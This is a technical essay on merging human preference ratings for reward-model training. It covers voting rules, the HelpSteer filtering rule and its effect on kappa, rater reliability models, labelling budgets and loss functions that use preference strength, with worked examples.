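Suppose five raters judge a pair on the HelpSteer2-Preference scale, where positive numbers favour the second response, and answer +1, +1, +1, −3 and −3.

| Rule | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | three against two | second response |
| Mean | (1 + 1 + 1 − 3 − 3)/5 = −0.6 | first response |
| Median | +1 | second response, slightly |

A majority vote counts every rater once and ignores how strong each preference is. Averaging the ratings lets two raters who see a large difference outweigh three who see a small one. That makes sense if the three were nearly guessing and the two had noticed a serious error, but less so if the two answer "much better" whenever they have any preference, because that habit gives them three times the influence of a cautious rater. The ratings alone don't show which is the case, though written reasons might.

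With an odd number of raters and no zero on the scale, the median rating always points to the same response as the majority. It also shows how strong the preference is, and one extreme rating can hardly change it.

With an even number of raters, a majority vote also needs a rule for splits. Splits are common in MultiPref, where each group (experts and crowdworkers) has only two raters per pair. Jha compared the experts' labels with the crowdworkers' under several conventions:

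| How to settle a split within a group | Groups' labels differ | Groups name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Use only pairs where both groups are unanimous | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Choose A over B, and either over a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Choose B over a tie, and a tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Choose A over a tie, and a tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% |

The share of pairs on which the two groups of raters choose opposite winners ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 percent, depending largely on how split votes are settled. The highest figure comes from settling splits in favour of A. Labels favour B 1.78 times as often as A, so this rule gives one group many A labels on pairs where the other group chose B. It also changed the positions of four of the six models on the leaderboard.

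Boubdir and colleagues had up to ten raters per comparison, averaged their votes, and declared a tie when the result was close. They set the threshold at 0.2 for two models from the same family and 0.1 otherwise, after looking at how much raters disagreed in each experiment. A threshold avoids treating a 5–4 vote the same as a 9–0 vote, but researchers should set it before they see the votes.

### The HelpSteer rule

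Nvidia's rule for HelpSteer2-Preference combines averaging with filtering:

1. Three to five raters judge each pair.
2. Keep the three ratings that are most similar.
3. Drop the pair if those three span more than two points.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
5. Drop the pair from training if the result is zero.

For example, if four raters give −3, −1, +2 and +3, dropping the −3 leaves −1, +2 and +3. These span four points, so the pair is discarded. Nvidia's *HelpSteer 3*, which describes the later dataset, gives a programming example with ratings of −1, −3 and −2, which average −2.

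The rule of averaging only the three closest scores comes from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), who used it in *HelpSteer2* for scores of single responses. In a presentation of that dataset, they justify the rule with an example in which five raters give scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The plain mean is 0.8, while the mean of the three closest scores is 0. In this example, the rater who gave a 4 probably did make a mistake.

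For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed 10 percent of tasks because the ratings were too far apart, then 22 percent of the rest because the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, about 70 percent of the tasks. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.843 after the first step and 0.878 after the second. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference under nearly the same rule, and attribute this to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering.

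Steps 3 to 5 amount to a single condition, that the three retained raters prefer the same response. Three ratings that span at most two points can include both directions only if all of them are −1 or +1, since −1 and +2 are three points apart. Such a set averages −1/3 or +1/3, which rounds to zero, so it doesn't reach training. Three ratings on the same side always reach training, because they can't span more than two points and their average can't round to zero.

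The five ratings at the start of this section pass easily. The rule keeps the three +1 ratings and drops the two from raters who found the first response much better. The pair then enters training as a slight preference for the second response, as if all five raters had answered +1. A developer who averaged all five ratings and rounded the result would have trained on the opposite label.

A pair with five ratings always passes the spread test, because at least three of the ratings must favour the same response. It can still be dropped at the last step if a mixed set such as −1, +1, +1 is exactly as close as +1, +1, +3 and the software picks the mixed set. The guaranteed pass matters because the extra raters went to contested samples. Wang, Dong and colleagues added two raters when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Samples averaged 3.41 raters, so about a fifth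 must have received the extra two. A pair whose first three preferences are +1, +1 and −3 fails the test, but if the extra raters give +1 and −3, it passes although the raters are still divided.

### How filtering raises kappa

The same arithmetic can show how much agreement the filter would report if there were none. Suppose three raters judge each pair and choose among the six answers entirely at random:

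| Stage | Random raters: pairs left | Random raters: weighted kappa | HelpSteer2-Preference: pairs left | HelpSteer2-Preference: weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.489 |
| After the spread filter | 28% | 0.83 | 90% | 0.843 |
| After dropping zeros | 25% | 0.86 | about 70% | 0.878 |

In the last row, the surviving ratings of a pair share a direction but have unrelated strengths of 1, 2 or 3. The average squared difference within a pair is 4/3, and between ratings from different pairs it is 28/3, so kappa is 1 − 1/7. (If the software counts positions on the scale instead of the printed numbers, the two filtered figures are 0.76 and 0.77.)

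A kappa of 0.878 after this filter is therefore almost no evidence that the raters were careful. The raw kappa of 0.489 is much better evidence, and so is the share of pairs the filter kept. It would have removed three quarters of the pairs if the raters had answered at random, and it removed less than a third of HelpSteer's, although the pairs with extra raters account for some of that difference. The filter may well improve a reward model by removing pairs in which neither response is clearly better, but we can't tell from kappa whether it does.

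Selection also makes it hard to interpret the rise in agreement on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, where kappa went from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. During the first rise, Nvidia and its contractor clarified the guidelines, but they also kept only the three closest scores and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. Across all stages, they excluded about half of all annotations. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from clearer guidelines.

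In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters of multilingual pairs probably agreed about as closely as the other raters, although their kappa is lower (0.857, compared with 0.894 to 0.897). Their ratings are less spread out, which reduces the disagreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa for the same amount of actual disagreement. If the final labels are about as spread out as the individual ratings, the average squared difference between two raters is about 0.83 for multilingual pairs and 0.87 for general ones.

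### An audit that inherited the filter

The September 2026 audit of HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* compared each answer set aside with the direction on which the other raters agreed:

| Average strength of the other ratings | Answers set aside | Same direction as the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
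| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The public data show perfect agreement in almost 4,000 cases because they contain only the ratings that remained after filtering. Without filtering, human raters would be very unlikely to agree so consistently. Nvidia collected three to five ratings per pair, but its description of the release mentions ratings from up to three raters. In *dedup filtered HS3*, a copy of the dataset that someone has processed further, the lists of individual ratings also contain one to three entries.

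The audit's counts confirm this. If a pair has three ratings in the same direction, any of them can be set aside as the answer. If the ratings split two to one, only the dissenting rating can, because setting aside either of the others leaves two that disagree. The audit obtained 7,165 usable answers from 2,467 pairs. With three ratings per pair, that requires 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones. The 118 dissenting ratings make up 3.65 percent of the 3,236 answers in the weakest group, the same disagreement rate the audit found there.

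After the spread filter, ratings can conflict only if all three are −1 or +1. If either of the other two raters answered 2 or 3, the third must favour the same response or the filter would have removed the pair, so the filter alone guarantees both 100 percent figures. Raters who answered at random would have scored 90, 100 and 100 percent on this test. The 3.65 percent disagreement remains only because Nvidia releases pairs whose ratings average zero. Among the pairs it uses for training, all three groups would show 100 percent.

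The filter therefore leaves the audit with almost no independent evidence about preference strength. The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did not depend on agreement between raters. It showed a more believable gap between strong and slight preferences, though from very few comparisons. MultiPref keeps all four ratings, so running the audit on it would be a better test.

### Discussion and expert verdicts

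A developer can ask raters to resolve conflicting answers instead of merging them by formula. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends this for disagreements that come from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, which a project can usually settle by correcting the error or clarifying the task. When raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, it recommends recording the disagreement instead.

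*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a procedure for labelling images, with AI models as raters. Three raters classify each image independently. If they disagree, each sees the arguments for every label and reconsiders once. If all three now agree, their answer becomes the label. Otherwise the image goes to three stronger raters, who decide by majority, and a 2–1 verdict is marked as uncertain.

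Human raters who discuss a pair have to read both responses at least once more. Discussion also makes their votes dependent on each other. The recorded answer is the same whether a rater found a real mistake or gave in to a confident colleague. Storing the first votes with the final label would at least show how often discussion changed raters' minds, and in which direction.

Expert adjudication works best when there is something to check, such as a proof or a dosage. When the question is which answer is better overall, experts have personal preferences and make mistakes, as other raters do. MultiPref's two experts disagreed on half of the pairs, so the verdict of a single expert would often have depended on which expert judged the pair.

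### Weighting raters by reliability

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene tackled a medical version of this problem, in which several clinicians assess the same patient, their records differ, and nobody knows the truth. Their method estimates the truth and each observer's error rates together. For pairs of responses it works like this:

1. For each pair, take the vote share as the initial probability that a response is the true winner.
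2. Treating those probabilities as correct, estimate how often each rater picks the true winner.
3. Use the raters' estimated accuracy to recalculate the probabilities for every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The full method estimates each rater's error rate separately for pairs that the first response truly wins and pairs that the second truly wins, so it can capture a rater's habit of favouring one position. In the simplest version, each rater k has a single accuracy q_k, and step 3 starts with even odds that A is the true winner. It multiplies these odds by q_k/(1 − q_k) for each rater who chose A and divides them by the same ratio for each rater who chose B.

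Suppose Eva is right 90 percent of the time, and Finn and Gus are each right 60 percent of the time. Eva picks A and the other two pick B. The odds in favour of A are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so A has an 80 percent probability of being the true winner, although it lost the vote.

In a second example, the method estimates raters' accuracies from their votes alone. Hana, Ivo and Jun judge ten pairs. Hana and Ivo agree on all ten, while Jun agrees with them on six. Based on vote shares, the probability that Hana and Ivo's choice is correct is 100 percent on the six unanimous pairs and 67 percent on the other four. Step 2 then estimates Hana's and Ivo's accuracy at 87 percent each and Jun's at 73 percent. These estimates raise the probability that Hana and Ivo are correct on a split pair from 67 to 94 percent. The next round puts their accuracy at 97 percent and Jun's at 62 percent. After a few more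 rounds, their estimated accuracy is about 100 percent and Jun's is about 60 percent.

That conclusion is sensible if Jun is careless, but the same votes would result if Hana and Ivo both liked long answers and Jun liked short ones. The method assumes that every pair has one true winner and that raters err independently, so it counts a shared taste as accuracy and an unusual taste as error. It therefore works much better for questions of fact than for questions of style.

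*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) reviews two ways to build reliability into the Bradley–Terry model. With d as the score gap between A and B, the probability that rater k picks A is either

q_k·σ(d) + (1 − q_k)·σ(−d)

or

σ(α_k·d)

In the first formula, the rater reports the opposite of what the model implies with probability 1 − q_k, however obvious the pair is. In the second, a rater with a low α_k is noisy on close pairs but still fairly reliable on clear ones. Suppose one rater has q_k = 0.8 and another has α_k = 0.5. On a pair where 75 percent of ideal raters would choose A, the first rater picks A 65 percent of the time and the second 63 percent. On a 99 percent pair, the first picks A 79 percent of the time and the second 91 percent. A few obvious pairs can therefore show which formula fits a rater better.

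Both formulas can describe a rater who systematically prefers the worse response, with q_k below one half or α_k below zero. The model then counts that rater's vote for A as evidence for B. This is useful if the rater mixed up the ends of the scale, but perverse if the rater has a minority taste. The votes alone can't show which raters are reversed, because flipping the sign of every score and every rater's reliability gives the same probabilities, so the analyst has to assume that most raters are right.

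Typical datasets offer little data for estimating each rater's reliability. HelpSteer2's raters seldom judged the same items, and its public release contains no rater identities, as Jha notes. HelpSteer3-Preference had over 6,400 raters for about 40,000 pairs, with fewer than 20 retained ratings per rater on average. Reliability weighting is more practical with a small team whose members often rate the same items.

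*STABLEVAL* (2026) applies a related model of rater errors to the evaluation of AI systems. It gives each item partial credit based on the probability that the answer was correct, instead of choosing one label. In simulations and on several human-rated benchmarks, it produced more stable rankings than majority vote when raters differed in reliability or some were adversarial, which are the conditions it was designed for.

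### How many raters to use

If every rater independently picks the better response with the same probability, a majority vote is right this often:

| One rater | Three raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Adding raters removes the smallest share of errors on the closest pairs. Real raters also share weaknesses. Suppose each rater is right 82.5 percent of the time on four fifths of the pairs but only 20 percent of the time on the rest, where a confident false statement fools most people. One rater then averages 70 percent. A majority vote reaches only 75.6 percent with three raters and 77.9 percent with five, and no number of raters can push it above 80 percent.

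The same table is less reassuring when raters disagree because of taste rather than error. Suppose 30 percent of people consistently prefer concise answers in pairs where the majority prefers detailed ones. With one randomly chosen rater per pair, 30 percent of the labels favour the concise answer. With a majority vote of three raters, the share falls to 21.6 percent, and with five it falls to 16.3 percent. Adding raters therefore reduces the share of minority opinions in the labels as much as it would reduce the same share of mistakes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research that found majority voting can under-represent social groups, and work that treats the choice of an aggregation rule as a decision about values.

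A developer needs many more raters to measure how divided opinion is. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the vote share from m independent raters as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share. If the true share is 70 percent, the standard error is 26 percentage points with three raters, 20 with five, and still 4.6 with a hundred.

The alternative is to spend the money on new pairs. Here is what 6,000 judgements buy if raters are right 70 percent of the time:

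| Raters per pair | Pairs | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Rough equivalent in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,800 | 960 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,568 | 432 | 645 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1,004 | 196 | 545 |

The last column uses the rule of thumb that N labels with accuracy q are worth about N(2q − 1)² perfect ones. Wrong labels cancel out correct ones on similar pairs, which leaves an average signal of 2q − 1 per label, and the number of labels needed for a given precision grows with the inverse square of that signal. By this measure, using one rater per pair is clearly better than using several, and it also exposes the reward model to more varied text.

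*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports the same conclusion with another kind of data. It studied how well a few labels predict the answers of a whole panel of raters in three datasets about emotion. In one dataset, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.583 nats (a unit of information), and the second by only 0.221. With a fixed budget, spreading votes across items beat concentrating them in all 15 settings tested, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The researchers don't present this as a universal rule.

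In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) found an exception. They trained classifiers on poker hands and images of digits, with deliberately corrupted labels. As the noise increased, checking old labels became more valuable than adding new examples. The rule of thumb can't account for this result because it assumes that errors average out, whereas a neural network may memorise wrong labels, and enough of them can make its predictions unreliable.

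Experience with language models is mixed. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic relied on diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd instead of a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Nvidia, by contrast, went from one rater per response in the first HelpSteer dataset to at least three in HelpSteer2. Reward models built on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 66.1 on RewardBench with the first dataset, 73.9 with Anthropic's data and 88.8 with HelpSteer2's 10,000 or so pairs. But HelpSteer2 also had newer prompts and better responses from more models, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the extra raters.

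*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set produced almost no improvement, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion. People and AI together selected and corrected the curated pairs, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per human-annotated pair. These results don't show whether a developer should pay for a second rating of each pair or a first rating of a new one.

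A reasonable default seems to be to have one rater judge most pairs and several judge a random subset, to measure how noisy the labels are. If single raters are little better than chance, Bertram and colleagues' result is a reason to collect more votes per pair.

### More raters for hard pairs

A developer can assign more raters to some pairs than to others. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes two adaptive strategies for image labels. One collects labels for each item until confidence passes a threshold, up to a fixed maximum number of labels. The other starts with one label per item, then repeatedly requests another for the item whose label is most uncertain until the budget runs out.

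Stopping early can save many votes. Suppose raters are right 70 percent of the time and the developer stops as soon as one response leads by two votes. The label is then right 84.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than with a fixed panel of five, and takes an average of 3.4 votes. The maximum number of votes matters because a pair that truly divides people may take many votes to produce a two-vote lead, and the winner is then mostly a matter of luck.

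Early stopping also distorts the record of disagreement. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, the first two votes will agree 58 percent of the time, and the record will show no dissent. Anyone who wants to use vote shares later should draw a separate random sample with a fixed number of raters.

Choosing which pairs to show raters can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. Boubdir and colleagues used the models' own word probabilities to sort pairs by how much the two responses differed. The top fifth of the list produced up to 54 percent fewer ties than a random order. This helps a developer find out which of two finished models is better, but training a reward model also requires close comparisons. In simulations with 100 items, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that a method that selects informative pairs ranked the items best for most numbers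 of comparisons. The ordinary Bradley–Terry approach overtook it only after more than 17,500 comparisons. The simulations compared the same items many times, whereas each response in a reward-model dataset usually appears once.

A 2026 statistical survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats choosing the pair and choosing the rater as one problem, and describes a method that selects both together. For example, three votes on a difficult proof are of little use if the raters can't follow it.

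### Checking and paying raters

None of these rules can recover a judgement that a rater never made. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. This is the first reliability formula above with q = (1 + η)/2, and the 10 percent of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed corresponds to η = 0.9. Liu, Wang and colleagues ask how an employer can find out η and how to pay raters so that it rises.

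The usual way to check raters is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs. On close pairs, this does little to separate careful raters from careless ones. Suppose careful raters and the expert each have a 70 percent chance of choosing response A. A fully careful rater will agree with the expert 58 percent of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs will agree 56.4 percent of the time. Telling those two raters apart with a 5 percent risk of error in either direction takes about 10,000 checks. Real datasets contain clearer pairs, but Liu, Wang and colleagues found that even the best possible test required 100 to 500 checks per rater on three of the four datasets they examined. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an employer who can afford that many expert judgements might as well have the experts do the labelling.

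One proposal is to show raters some of their own pairs again. The chance of a repeated answer is (1 + (1 − δ)·η)/2, where δ is the chance that even a careful rater is in effect guessing the second time. With δ = 0.1, the two raters in the example repeat themselves 95 and 86 percent of the time, and about 110 repeats are enough to tell them apart. This method also avoids penalising raters for unusual tastes, which is a risk when a contractor removes raters for disagreeing with their colleagues, as happened with HelpSteer2.

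The advantage depends heavily on δ. Participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeat test chose the same response only 68 percent of the time. If they were all fully careful, δ would be 0.64, and an employer would need about 1,900 repeats per rater.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare paying raters a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. Under both schemes, the employer does worse than if it could observe quality directly. With n checks that each carry an amount of information I, this shortfall shrinks like 1/√(I·n·log n) for the bonus and like 1/(I·n) for proportional pay. Four times as many checks therefore cut the shortfall to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half under the bonus. No contract shrinks it faster than proportional pay does. These results assume that raters can adjust their effort continuously.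 Earlier research that allowed only a few fixed levels of effort favoured the threshold bonus.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies a third kind of check, golden questions, which have known answers and which the employer mixes in with the others. One of its models represents a rater's commitment as a multiplier on the score gap, like α_k above. The multiplier is 1 for an ideal rater and 0 for one who answers at random. Golden questions are easy to score and hard to dispute. But a preference question has a known answer only if nearly everyone agrees on it, so a rater can pass every golden question and still guess whenever two responses are close in quality.

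## Loss functions that use preference strength

When training starts, each pair usually has a single rating, often the average of several raters' answers. On Nvidia's scale, an average of 2 may come from three raters who all answered "better", or from three who answered "slightly better", "better" and "much better", but the training code receives the same number. Most developers discard the preference strength at this point. Those who keep it have to decide whether to treat it as a distance between scores, a reason to give the pair more weight, or the chance that someone else would agree.

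### Five treatments of the same rating

Let d be the winner's score minus the loser's, and let k be the preference strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better".

| Treatment | Loss for the pair | Assumption about strength |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | −log σ(d) | it adds nothing useful to the direction |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m_k) | it is a distance in score units, known in advance |
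| Scaled loss | −w_k · log σ(d) | strong preferences deserve more weight than weak ones |
| Soft label | −p_k · log σ(d) − (1 − p_k) · log σ(−d) | it gives the probability that the winner is better |
| Ordinal regression | −log P(answer k, given d) | raters perceive d with noise and report the interval it falls in |

Meta introduced the margin in *Llama 2* (2023) so that the reward model would learn to give clearly different responses scores that are further apart. Margins can also come from pointwise ratings, as in an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* where scores of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. Wang and colleagues proposed the scaled loss, calling it Scaled Bradley–Terry. It works much like showing the network a "much better" pair three times as often as a "slightly better" one.

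Afsharrad and colleagues trace such soft labels to a 2024 report on Apple's language models and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example probabilities for a four-step scale. They object that developers choose all these margins, weights and probabilities by hand, without a model of how raters pick a step. Their method, ordinal regression, learns the boundaries between steps from the ratings.

### One pair under four losses

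Suppose the rating is "much better", but the reward model gives the winner a lead of only 0.5. The table shows each loss, its push (how fast the loss falls as the lead grows) and the lead that would minimise it.

| Treatment | Loss | Push | Best lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.474 | 0.378 | none |
| Margin of 3 | 2.579 | 0.924 | none |
| Weight of 3 | 1.422 | 1.133 | none |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.499 | 0.328 | 2.94 |

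The plain loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.474, and the scaled loss is three times that. The margin turns a lead of 0.5 into a shortfall of 2.5, so the loss becomes ln(1 + e^(2.5)). The loss for the opposite verdict is 0.974, and the soft label gives it 5 percent of the weight and the plain loss 95 percent.

For the plain, margin and scaled losses, the push is 1 − σ(d), 1 − σ(d − 3) and 3 × (1 − σ(d)), respectively. All three shrink as the lead grows but never reach zero, so no finite lead minimizes these losses. With the soft label, the push is 0.95 − σ(d), which reaches zero at a lead of ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. At larger leads, the push is negative and moves the two scores closer together.

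The size of a loss has no effect on training by itself, since only the push changes the network. Here is the push at several leads, again for a "much better" pair:

| Winner's current lead | −3 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Margin of 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weight of 3 | 2.86 | 1.13 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.33 | −0.003 | −0.05 |

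The margin and the weight affect different pairs. A weight of 3 triples the gradient from a strong-preference pair that the model orders wrongly, but adds little once the model scores the preferred response much higher. A margin hardly changes the gradient from a wrongly ordered pair, but it continues to widen the score gap in pairs that the model already orders correctly.

Wang and colleagues prefer the weight partly because the margin loss is high for some correctly ordered pairs. When the preferred response leads by 1 and is rated "much better", the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They warn that such a high loss could move the model away from a correct prediction. But at that lead the two losses have gradients of similar size, 0.88 and 0.81, and training on either would widen the lead. Any harm would have to come through the margin's effect on other pairs.

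A margin of 3 and a soft label of 0.95 correspond to almost the same lead, because a lead of 3 means a 95.3 percent preference in the Bradley–Terry model. Training with the soft label aims for that lead. The margin loss still pushes the two scores apart when a pair has just reached it, about as strongly as the plain loss does for a pair with no lead.

The loss functions also differ in how they handle conflicting ratings. A dataset contains many pairs that the network can barely distinguish, and raters don't always prefer the same kind of response. The next table gives the best lead for response A when three quarters of such ratings favour A and one quarter favour B. For the strongest preference and a slight one, respectively, it uses Llama 2's margins of 3 and 1, weights of 3 and 1, and soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75.

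| Treatment | All ratings say "much better" | A "slightly better", B "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Margin | 3.70 | 1.71 |
| Scaled loss | 1.10 | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.97 | 0.30 |

In the first case, the margin more than triples the gap between the scores, so they no longer give the share of raters who would choose A. In the second case, one strong preference cancels three slight ones under the scaled loss, as it would if the ratings were averaged. Both methods risk favouring raters who readily answer "much better".

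### Experiments with margins and weights

Strength labels indicate how predictable a preference is. On Meta's helpfulness test set, Llama 2's helpfulness reward model picked the raters' choice in 80.7 percent of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5 percent of "better" pairs, 60.9 percent of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7 percent of "negligibly better" pairs. According to *Llama 2*, the margin improved accuracy mainly on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, as the calculation above would suggest.

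Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. A plausible reason is that a network trained on many similar pairs can infer how much better one response is from how evenly raters split, without a label for preference strength. If so, strength labels should help most when data are scarce. Meta also began having raters edit the winning response to improve it for some prompts, which gave a ranking of three responses instead of two.

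*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates the preference strength of each pair instead of asking raters for it. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, training loss fell faster than on the rest while validation loss rose, which is a sign of overfitting. Adding a margin alone brought only a minor improvement on those pairs. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss, and combining them with a margin worked particularly well. This makes sense if the network was widening score gaps that were already wide enough, since only soft labels penalize gaps that grow too wide. Adding a margin to the whole dataset also helped.

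Wang and colleagues compared three of the losses on identical data in 2024. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference and tested them on RewardBench:

| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model itself | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| A regression model trained on helpfulness scores | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons. Training with the plain loss lowered that score slightly, the margin loss left it unchanged, and only the scaled loss raised it. The scaled loss scored highest overall from both starting points, which is better evidence than a single win. But among the models trained from the chat model, the plain loss scored highest on reasoning (97.9, against 96.0 for the scaled loss) and the margin loss scored highest on safety (94.6, against 93.2).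 The scaled loss gained most on difficult chat comparisons, where it scored 83.5 against 80.3 for the plain loss.

These gaps are also small compared with the effects of other choices in the same project. The best scaled model fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the researchers put back the pairs on which raters disagreed widely, and to 92.3 when they also averaged all the ratings instead of the three closest. How a developer merges the ratings can therefore matter as much as the loss. The researchers also chose checkpoints by RewardBench score, which adds to the doubt about such small differences.

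RewardBench can no longer show which loss function is better. By 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues considered it irrelevant for the best reward models, which scored above 95 percent. They also pointed to artefacts in the test. In its mathematics pairs, for example, only the correct solution puts its answer in a box, so a reward model can pick the winner without checking the mathematics. They trained their own reward models with the scaled loss, citing the 2024 comparison.

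### Learning the thresholds between steps

Ordinal regression extends Rao and Kupper's model of ties from one threshold on each side to several, so that the rater's noisy perception of the gap determines the strength of the answer as well as its direction. Let d now be A's score minus B's, and let the thresholds be t₁ < t₂ < t₃ on A's side, with their mirror images on B's side:

P(A much better) = σ(d − t₃)

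P(A better) = σ(d − t₂) − σ(d − t₃)

P(A slightly better) = σ(d − t₁) − σ(d − t₂)

P(equal) = σ(d + t₁) − σ(d − t₁)

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A leads by 0.5 as in the worked case. The model then predicts these answers:

| | Much better | Better | Slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 7.6% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| For B | 2.9% | 9.0% | 15.0% |

The remaining 23.1 percent are "equal". If the actual rating is "much better" for A, the loss is −ln 0.076, or 2.579, the same as the margin loss with a margin of 3. The two formulas are the same for the strongest rating, except that ordinal regression learns the margin. They differ for weaker ratings. For example, "better" is most probable when the gap is halfway between the second and third thresholds, here 2.25, and the loss rises again if the gap grows beyond that.

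When the scores and thresholds are learned together, nothing fixes their scale. For example, suppose a pair has a gap of 1 and is rated "slightly better", for which the interval is 0.5 to 1.5. The rating has a probability of 24 percent and a loss of 1.41. If every score and threshold is multiplied by ten, the gap is still in the middle of its interval, but the probability rises to 99 percent and the loss falls to 0.013. Afsharrad and colleagues proved that if every training pair falls in its correct interval, scaling up this way always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best solution. In their experiments, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. They therefore add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds, which worked best with λ between 0.1 and 5.

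They tried three versions of the method. The best uses the probabilities above with symmetric thresholds. The second learns separate thresholds for each side of the scale, to allow for habits such as being more cautious about strong praise than strong criticism. Separate thresholds can capture a bias towards one position but not a difference between praise and criticism, because the two sides differ only in which response comes first, and praise for one response is criticism of the other. This version did worse than the symmetric one in 10 of 12 comparisons. The third adds up a logistic penalty for every threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of, so larger mistakes receive a larger total penalty.

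The March 2026 study trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. It tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test in which a wrong response may differ from the right one by a single word. The table shows the percent correct in each setting for the symmetric ordinal loss and for the best of the margin, scaled and soft-label losses.

| Data and model | RM-Bench: best of the three | RM-Bench: ordinal | RewardBench: best of the three | RewardBench: ordinal |
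|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 (margin) | 65.1 | 80.2 (margin) | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 63.0 (scaled) | 64.7 | 80.0 (scaled) | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.7 (soft label) | 63.7 | 80.7 (soft label) | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.3 (scaled) | 67.6 | 80.5 (soft label) | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 62.0 (margin) | 60.1 | 75.6 (scaled) | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 (margin) | 61.5 | 73.0 (scaled) | 76.4 |

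The symmetric ordinal loss has the highest total score of all six methods in four of the six RM-Bench settings and three of the six RewardBench settings. It also has the highest average across settings, with 63.8 on RM-Bench and 78.5 on RewardBench. The margin loss averages 62.8 and 75.4, the scaled loss 62.0 and 76.8, and the soft label 59.9 and 73.8. None of these three consistently beats the other two. The ordinal loss is the best choice for a developer who can't test all four, but testing would often lead to a different choice.

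Chance may explain many of these differences, because each figure comes from a single training run. The study's noise test indicates roughly how much results vary. The researchers moved 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the HelpSteer2 labels up or down by one step, which never reverses a preference. The RewardBench average was 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6 in those runs, and 84.3 with clean labels. Moving every label surely does at least as much damage as moving three quarters of them, so a difference of nearly four points can arise mostly by chance, and most gaps in the table are smaller than that. Replacing labels at random had a clearer effect, with averages of 80.4, 75.7, 72.2 and 53.2 as the share of random labels rose.

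Part of the ordinal losses' advantage may also come from extra data. The HelpSteer2 files in this study contain 9,125 pairs, including roughly 2,000 with an average preference of zero that Nvidia left out of its own training. The ordinal model can learn from these pairs as near ties, but the other losses may not have used them.

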